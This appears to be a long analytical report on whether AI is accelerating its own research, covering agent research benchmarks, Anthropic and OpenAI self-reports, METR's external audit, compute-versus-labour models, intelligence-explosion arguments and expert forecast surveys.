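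In Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, which is further evidence that AI can make good decisions within a project. Choosing the project is a different task, which Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge they didn't test either.

These gains matter for whether AI could sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's feedback is too weak for this, but they left out improvements in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including those improvements would make progress self-sustaining under most of the plausible assumptions, but only if AI directed every experiment and the laboratory spent nothing on human researchers. They also assume that skill on problems that fit on one chip improves at the same rate as skill in a leading laboratory's largest experiments.

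### Whole research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of a model's data. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

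Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves, so engineering was not the reason for the rejections. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both authors said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, so a lack of initial ideas wasn't the main problem either. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals of a certain kind and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

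More resources probably would not have helped. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and their papers still fell short after Kirgis and colleagues gave them an extra day. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their claims, though they needed to start again with a better approach.

It's hard to tell whether the agents failed because they lacked ability or because they had bad habits. If they could recognise good research but gave up too early, training them to persist might fix the problem. If they couldn't tell which criticisms mattered most, they would need better judgement. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the explanation. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the cause doesn't seem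 to be specific to one model.

On TasteVal's scored problems, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human attempts, so it was almost as good as an expert at choosing experiments when it had a score to improve. But experts firmly rejected the papers it wrote when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. This supports the suspicion that automatically scored tests make agents look more capable of research than they are.

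However, two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original work had taken people months, so another human team might also have failed to match it in six days. Developers have since released stronger models than Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026, but it doesn't show that the problem will last.

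### Finding something new

In part of its first experiment, Prime Intellect tried to get original ideas from agents by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check. The agents made many proposals, but none improved on the starting method. In the later experiment, the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy anything directly. Prime Intellect still found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs.

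Poor testing may explain some of these failures. When the agents in the first experiment tried a new optimiser, they didn't always adjust the basic settings to suit it, so a good idea could look useless. Prime Intellect wasn't convinced that the agents were right to abandon all the ideas they did.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model look for inventions in 540 of the models' final submissions by comparing them with the existing literature. It classified none as containing a genuinely new part. It also found no inventions in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, or in the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified a known component. People given 40 hours of chip time on a well-defined problem apparently have little need to invent anything, so this test can't show whether they're better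 at inventing than AI.

A new result does not always require a new idea. Opus 4.7 combined and adjusted methods people had already published to set a record that no person had reached at the time. If enough useful combinations remain, AI could improve for a long time without any agent inventing something like Muon. The speedrun's history suggests that people need to invent more as they use up the existing methods they can borrow, but it covers only one small model.

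None of these tests requires an idea that no human researcher could have. A test that compares AI with people has to use a problem on which people can make progress. It can therefore show that AI can match human researchers, but not that people can find everything human-level AI requires.

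## What AI developers report about their own research

In tests, AI agents work on problems that someone else has chosen. AI companies can also see how much of their real research AI does and whether their progress has sped up. But they choose what to measure and publish, and few outsiders have seen the data.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. By its count, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may be biased. The share could also rise without AI replacing anyone. If people did 100 pieces of work and Claude led another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share would be 26%.

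In the same month, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled person busy for a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked. Before June, they had worked less than people did. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure counts agents' hours equally whether or not they lead to a finding.

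OpenAI also reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them.

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successes. This figure doesn't measure how much human work remained, because it treats one correction the same as twenty. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of those six hours.

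### How much faster people work

In a randomised trial that METR (2025) ran with experienced open-source developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they thought it was making them faster. METR also had an agent attempt a few of the tasks alone, and its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. METR describes the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own speed.

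Most of the later figures are estimates of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. According to gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview that March, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with it.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put the figure at around 12 on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for a model called Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls. Staff may also be counting work they would never have done without AI, which is probably worth less than the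 rest. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much more people achieve with a more capable model.

### Why more code need not mean more progress

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But people have to review that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint. If each change takes a colleague half an hour to check, and every engineer goes from writing one change a day to eight, then the time each engineer spends checking other people's changes rises from half an hour a day to four hours.

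This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If AI also reviewed the code, something else would become the constraint, such as the chips needed to test new ideas. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any earlier month on record, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

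The need for compute helps explain how staff could feel many times faster while their company speeds up much less. Ho and Whitfill's weights are a third for labour and the rest for compute. With those weights, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, and making them twelve times as productive multiplies it by about 2.3.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

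In November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside check of a developer's progress, in which it estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR compared the pace in October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought the true speedup could be from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

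Anthropic had published lower figures in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold. The later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7-fold. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi notes that, judging from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise continued at its old rate.

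METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that about 80% of it came from AI. If so, AI raised the pace about 1.7-fold and other causes brought it to 1.9, which is consistent with the statement in the Opus 5.5 card. It is less clear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *Iron Makes Iron* quotes Anthropic's filing for a planned stock market listing, which says the company "may imminently meet" that threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

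The acceleration may depend on compute more than METR's finding about training suggests. *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Researchers use chips to run experiments and agents as well as to train finished models. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding agents and similar tools grew 100-fold in six months, according to a company statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. If the same is happening at Anthropic, part of what METR attributes to AI required many more chips. Progress would then lose that source of growth if the supply of chips stopped growing.

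METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

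Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says revealing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it's hard to know exactly how much.

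AI developers may understate what their models can do as well as exaggerate it. A company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, but a company that has promised precautions once AI speeds up its research enough also has a reason to report less. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration overall. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research.

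### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Anthropic's progress could double in speed without AI being able to sustain the acceleration, because the company was also adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September how strong the feedback would have to be if those inputs stopped growing. Their calculation has three steps:

1. More research makes algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the returns to research effort, r, equal to 1. Doubling all past research therefore doubles efficiency.
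2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. Raising efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score, so doubling it adds about 4.5 points.
3. More capable models do more research. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort.

Written as a formula, the condition is

r × 6.5 × (growth in research effort per ECI point) > 1

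When r is 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has directly measured how much each additional point in a model's score speeds up engineers. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster at all. For the speedup between the two models, they use the fourfold figure that Anthropic staff reported, although the staff were describing Mythos Preview. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point, or a little over half of what's needed.

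The next table shows how much the answer depends on the speedup and on r. In the first row, the gain for staff is the same fourfold, but labour has only a third of the weight in research.

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | r needed for a self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.0 |

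Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also think research effort rises by less than staff productivity, because labour is only one input. The true r may also be below 1 now. If laboratories use far more compute to run agents, research effort has recently been growing faster than the calculation assumes. But many published estimates of r are above 1, and if r were 2, a return of 9% per point would already be enough.

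The return per point also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The average return over 16 points may therefore be much lower than the return on the last few. If staff productivity at Anthropic doubled between Mythos 5 and the model they were using in October, and research effort doubled with it, the return would be above 15% per point as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 points better. This estimate depends on the polls that METR considers very weak evidence. In a note about the paper, METR staff who co-wrote it call the whole calculation a very loose first draft.

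Feedback at about half the required strength could still produce the acceleration METR found. Suppose every gain from additional people and chips leads to a second gain half as large, which leads to a third half as large again, and so on. These gains add up to twice the original one. Progress can therefore be twice as fast as long as the numbers of people and chips keep growing at their usual rate. If they stopped growing, each round of gains would be smaller than the last and progress would slow.

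In the first row of the table, 3% is about a fifth of the required 15%, which is close to Naam's estimate that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his main arguments, which are that OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of research, that diminishing returns should make each gain in capability speed up research by less, that further progress will need exponentially more compute and money, and that there was no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

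METR's study makes the last of these arguments look much weaker, using results from unreleased models that Naam couldn't have seen. Feedback five times too weak would eventually raise the pace of progress by only about a quarter, while METR's central figures imply that AI has raised it by about 70%. But the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold speedup, fits Naam's estimate fairly well. Some of the acceleration may also be a one-time jump from staff learning to use agents. Naam's point about short tasks is hard to assess, because OpenAI's data on interventions don't show how much work people still had to do.

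The same essay presents Patel's argument for the other side. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI suddenly became good at, where a persistent worker can make many fairly easy gains. That may be right about the next few years, but he still needs a reason to think the easy gains won't run out.

### What people still decide

OpenAI sorted its agents' written output by the kind of research work it was for. Between January and August 2026, agents wrote more in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. That fraction may understate the agents' role in planning, because a decision that takes a paragraph to write can direct months of work. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

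According to gentic.news, Anthropic likewise sees people's remaining advantage as choosing which problems matter and noticing when an approach has reached a dead end. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. This fits the project in which experts rejected the papers that agents wrote but found little fault with the agents' engineering.

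These reports don't show whether people still make the important decisions because AI would make them badly. OpenAI says that its approach must depend on preserving human control, so it has a reason to keep people in charge even if a model could choose research directions well. A company could test this by letting a model choose some of its smaller projects and comparing the results with those of projects that people chose.

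The reports are fairly encouraging about whether research effort can grow as much as progress requires. AI already supplies part of that effort, including skilled work such as programming and fixing experiments. A laboratory can therefore increase its research effort faster than it can hire people, if it can get enough chips to run AI agents and test their ideas.

The reports are much less informative about whether AI progress will need ever more capable researchers. Companies measure how fast they progress and how much of the work AI does, but neither measure shows whether AI finds ideas that their researchers would never have found. Progress could double in speed even if AI only helped researchers reach the same ideas sooner.

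According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a future in which its trends level off in *When AI builds itself*, but considers this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. That is a good reason to expect progress to continue for some time, though a lab might also see no flattening while it was using up the last ideas within its reach.

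## Projections of compute, money and staff, and expert forecasts

AI laboratories have kept up their pace of progress by using far more chips, money and staff each year, but none of these can keep growing at recent rates for long. If that growth slows, progress will depend on how much of the research AI can take over and on whether extra thinking can make up for the slower growth in chips.

### Whether thinking can replace chips

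A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could use AI to produce as many ideas as it liked, but that would help only if better thinking meant it needed fewer or smaller tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

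Their method relies on price changes. When chips get cheaper, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per person, while a company that needs a set amount of compute for each researcher will hardly change the ratio. In the simpler of their two versions,

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2 means four times as much compute per researcher, and an elasticity of 0.5 means only 41% more.

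Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster than this relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means each can easily replace the other.

The other version assumes that researchers can learn whether an idea works in the largest models only by testing it in a model of nearly that size. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, and each has become more expensive. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a thousand times bigger, a frontier-sized experiment costs a hundred times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, this price rose faster than wages, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If more thinking could replace experiments, they would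 have had good reason to economise on them. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So both versions use the same purchases and wages, and they disagree because compute got cheaper per calculation and dearer per frontier-sized experiment.

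The two answers have very different consequences once AI can do all the work of researchers. With an elasticity above one, AI can sustain its own acceleration on a fixed number of chips if r, the returns to research effort, exceeds one. With an elasticity of exactly one, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed one. With an elasticity below one, the chips limit total research effort however much AI labour there is, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

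Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from only 27 yearly observations, and because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

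A compute bottleneck would still leave room for a large increase in speed. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight, the limit is

maximum speedup = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

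which gives 32 for an elasticity of 0.83 but only 2 for an elasticity of 0.5. A modest error in the elasticity therefore makes an enormous difference.

In a comment under the post, Davidson accepts an objection to the simple formula. The objection is that the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude, so if the two were poor substitutes, one would already have become a hard bottleneck. He thinks the objection is weaker if the relevant input is near-frontier experiments. There is little historical evidence on that case, because the largest training runs grew along with the compute for experiments.

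The most important question, then, is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by taking algorithms that work in small training runs and measuring how well they work in larger ones. If the small runs are a good guide, laboratories can do most of their research on few chips. They also suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group discovers. A test at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so very few organisations could carry one out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

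### How long a compute slowdown would delay AI

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) pessimistically assume that only compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, and that more thinking by people or AI cannot speed it up. Their model therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration by assumption.

In the model, compute lengthens AI's time horizon in two ways. Using rough figures from the paper, 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. 1% more experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about 0.95% more efficient, which has the same effect as 0.95% more training compute. Together, 1% more of both kinds of compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.9%. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model and let their numbers keep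 growing, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%.

They apply this to OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the old trend, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2029. With the projected compute, it would do so in 2033. A one-month horizon at 80% success would come seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

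Whitfill and colleagues checked the link between compute and time horizon in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the gains from compute may shrink slightly as models get larger. If they do, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

Recent progress has been faster than the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues cite in their forecast. At that rate, time horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to 16 hours around November 2026, but METR added a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours to its chart in May 2026. Under their forecasting model, faster growth in compute could explain this. However, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's own contribution, not to training compute. If METR is right, the forecasting model leaves out something important, and a compute slowdown would delay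 progress less than it predicts.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had made a milder prediction, that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would offset part of the slowdown. It also predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial amount of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

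Even in the pessimistic model, slower growth in compute doesn't stop progress. Progress would nearly stall only if compute hardly grew at all, much as progress nearly stalled for the laboratories with frozen research effort.

### Power, chips, money and researchers

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, while the world's stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips only by using a larger share of it or running for longer. If the largest run used 5% of the world's AI chips today, and training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year while the stock grew 3.3-fold, the largest run would need every chip in less than ten years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that training runs can already take three months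 or more, so developers can't easily make up the difference by training for longer.

Money also limits growth in compute. If a company spent $50 billion a year on compute and tripled its spending every year, after six years it would be spending more than the US economy produces. Cheaper chips allow compute to grow faster than spending, but they only postpone the limit. According to the same paper, leading AI companies are already using more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

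The evidence on power and construction is less precise. Cunningham and colleagues name power as a possible constraint but don't estimate when it would slow AI down. They cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and $85 billion worth of cancelled projects over three years. These figures show that construction has become harder in some places, but they don't measure how much compute was lost, because companies may have built some of that capacity elsewhere.

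Text from the internet may run short sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks. This is much harder in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. A data shortage could therefore hold back human-level AI even while AI kept improving at mathematics and code.

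The supply of researchers is also limited. If a laboratory with 5,000 staff kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would have about 400,000 after five years. But this is probably the easiest shortage to relieve, because AI can do part of the work. The same paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. That would more than make up for a shortage of researchers, but the estimate assumes that AI can become as able as they are.

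The main reply to all these limits is that better AI pays for more inputs. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which developers spend on chips and data to make the next AI system more capable. This loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if each 1% gain in capability brings in enough revenue to raise capability by more than another 1%. Nobody has good measurements of these quantities.

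AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's among the exceptions, but investors still fund much of their spending. If investors stopped, companies would have to cut their spending to match their revenue, and spending could then grow only as fast as revenue. If growth in compute fell from 4.5-fold to threefold a year, compute would double about a quarter fewer times each year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time horizons would also grow about a quarter more slowly, which is far from a stall, and the slowdown would be smaller if chips kept getting cheaper.

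But revenue has to keep growing too, and customers will pay more only if AI is worth more to them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study which found that consumers value chatbots at far more than AI companies earn, so there may be room to charge more. Investors could also cause a slowdown in AI progress by withdrawing their money if they came to expect one.

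Governments and companies may also slow AI progress on purpose. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that policymakers consider limiting how much AI's capabilities can increase within a given period. A pause could delay human-level AI by years, but it wouldn't show that ideas had become harder to find or that researchers couldn't find them.

### An intelligence explosion or a series of brakes

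The same paper, published in September 2026, has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. By mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations they cite, AI will complete research projects that take people months.

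They then consider what could prevent this from causing an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of progress in a matter of months. One possibility is diminishing returns, but using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, they calculate that full automation would speed up progress tenfold within about 18 months. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say there is no direct evidence on the time that training runs take. They also lack data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

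The tenfold figure assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck emerges. It also uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates from counting papers, which all fell below one when they allowed for a fixed supply of compute. With those lower values, progress would slow after full automation unless the supply of chips kept growing. The paper makes a good case that an explosion is possible, but its main calculation is towards the optimistic end of the evidence.

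Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he describes three kinds of friction:

1. AI agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when developers have to avoid making the model worse at something else.
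2. Additional agents achieve less and less. A researcher can make good use of three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions.
3. People decide who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that any company will hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI researchers working alone.

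Tests give some support to the first friction. Experts rejected the papers that agents wrote without a score to guide them, and models chose experiments less well when testers hid the scoring. The limit on how many agents a person can direct matters only while people assign the tasks. If AI learned to assign them, the remaining problem would be duplication, and *Infrathon* found that one long run usually beat several short ones. Competition between companies could quickly weaken the third friction, since a laboratory that trusted its AI with more compute might overtake one that didn't.

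In Interconnects' earlier *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), Lambert expected a great deal of progress but no obvious acceleration. That prediction now looks doubtful, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, although a speedup at the low end of its range, 1.3-fold, would be easy to miss. Lambert could still be right that the acceleration won't be self-reinforcing.

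Lambert thinks current methods could still produce AI that replaces most remote workers, and he doesn't predict a stall below human level. His doubts are about what would come next. He worries that improving scores won't lead to the kind of discovery that opens up a new approach to AI. That is close to the ability claim, but he doesn't say people would be unable to make such a discovery.

### What forecasters expect

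Forecasters have answered very different questions about AI's future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), and published its latest results in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a 2025 report. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study with only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Several of these surveys included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close in meaning to human-level AI but is defined differently in each survey.

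| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | When will AGI exist, if it does before 2100? | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When will unaided machines outperform people at every task, if science continues undisrupted? | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When could machines fully automate every occupation? | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
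| METR pilot, 2025 | Will effective compute grow three times as fast by 2029? | 20% for experts, 8% for superforecasters |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Will scaling up current methods produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the respondents' views about AI do. The researchers' median date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than their median date for machines outperforming people at every task, even though such machines could presumably do every job. Quoting only one of these dates could make the same researchers look confident or deeply sceptical.

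The institute's panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. The median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so someone who accepted both figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%.

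The question in the METR pilot was about effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency. A threefold acceleration is therefore a much stronger outcome than continued progress, and someone who gave it an 8% chance might still expect human-level AI fairly soon. Respondents to the AAAI survey could think current methods were insufficient and still expect researchers to find better ones. Their answer implies that AI's future depends on new ideas, but it doesn't show whether they thought those ideas would be hard to find.

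People who develop AI or specialise in forecasting it tend to expect faster progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the September paper on an intelligence explosion, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote a 2025 scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, forecasts the date when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date slightly earlier. The original forecast relied on METR's time horizons, which METR can no longer measure reliably for the strongest models.

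*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. The experts also disagreed widely with each other. A median date hides nearly all of the variation in their forecasts, about half of which came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

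### How earlier forecasts fared

AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2025, the median expert on Karger and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is only about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. In 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

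AI researchers also moved their own forecasts earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for the automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts that change this much in one year probably weren't based on much firm knowledge.

This record is a reason to expect progress sooner than the median forecaster does, but a weaker one than it seems. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and people tend to remember the most surprising answers. The clearest misses were also in mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI has improved fastest. Forecasters who underestimated AI at mathematics may not be overestimating how long AI will take to do nearly all skilled work.

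The errors also come from a period when compute, money and staff all grew rapidly. Someone who extended the trend would have forecast those years better than most experts, but would have had no way to predict when the inputs would stop growing.

### Whether surveys ask about a stall

Most of these questions make it hard for respondents to predict a stall. AI Impacts told researchers to assume that science would continue undisrupted, which excludes delays from war or a collapse in funding. One question for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and respondents couldn't reject all three. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also had to correct its report of the results, because it had asked respondents to predict how the panel would later judge the outcome rather than how likely each scenario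 was.

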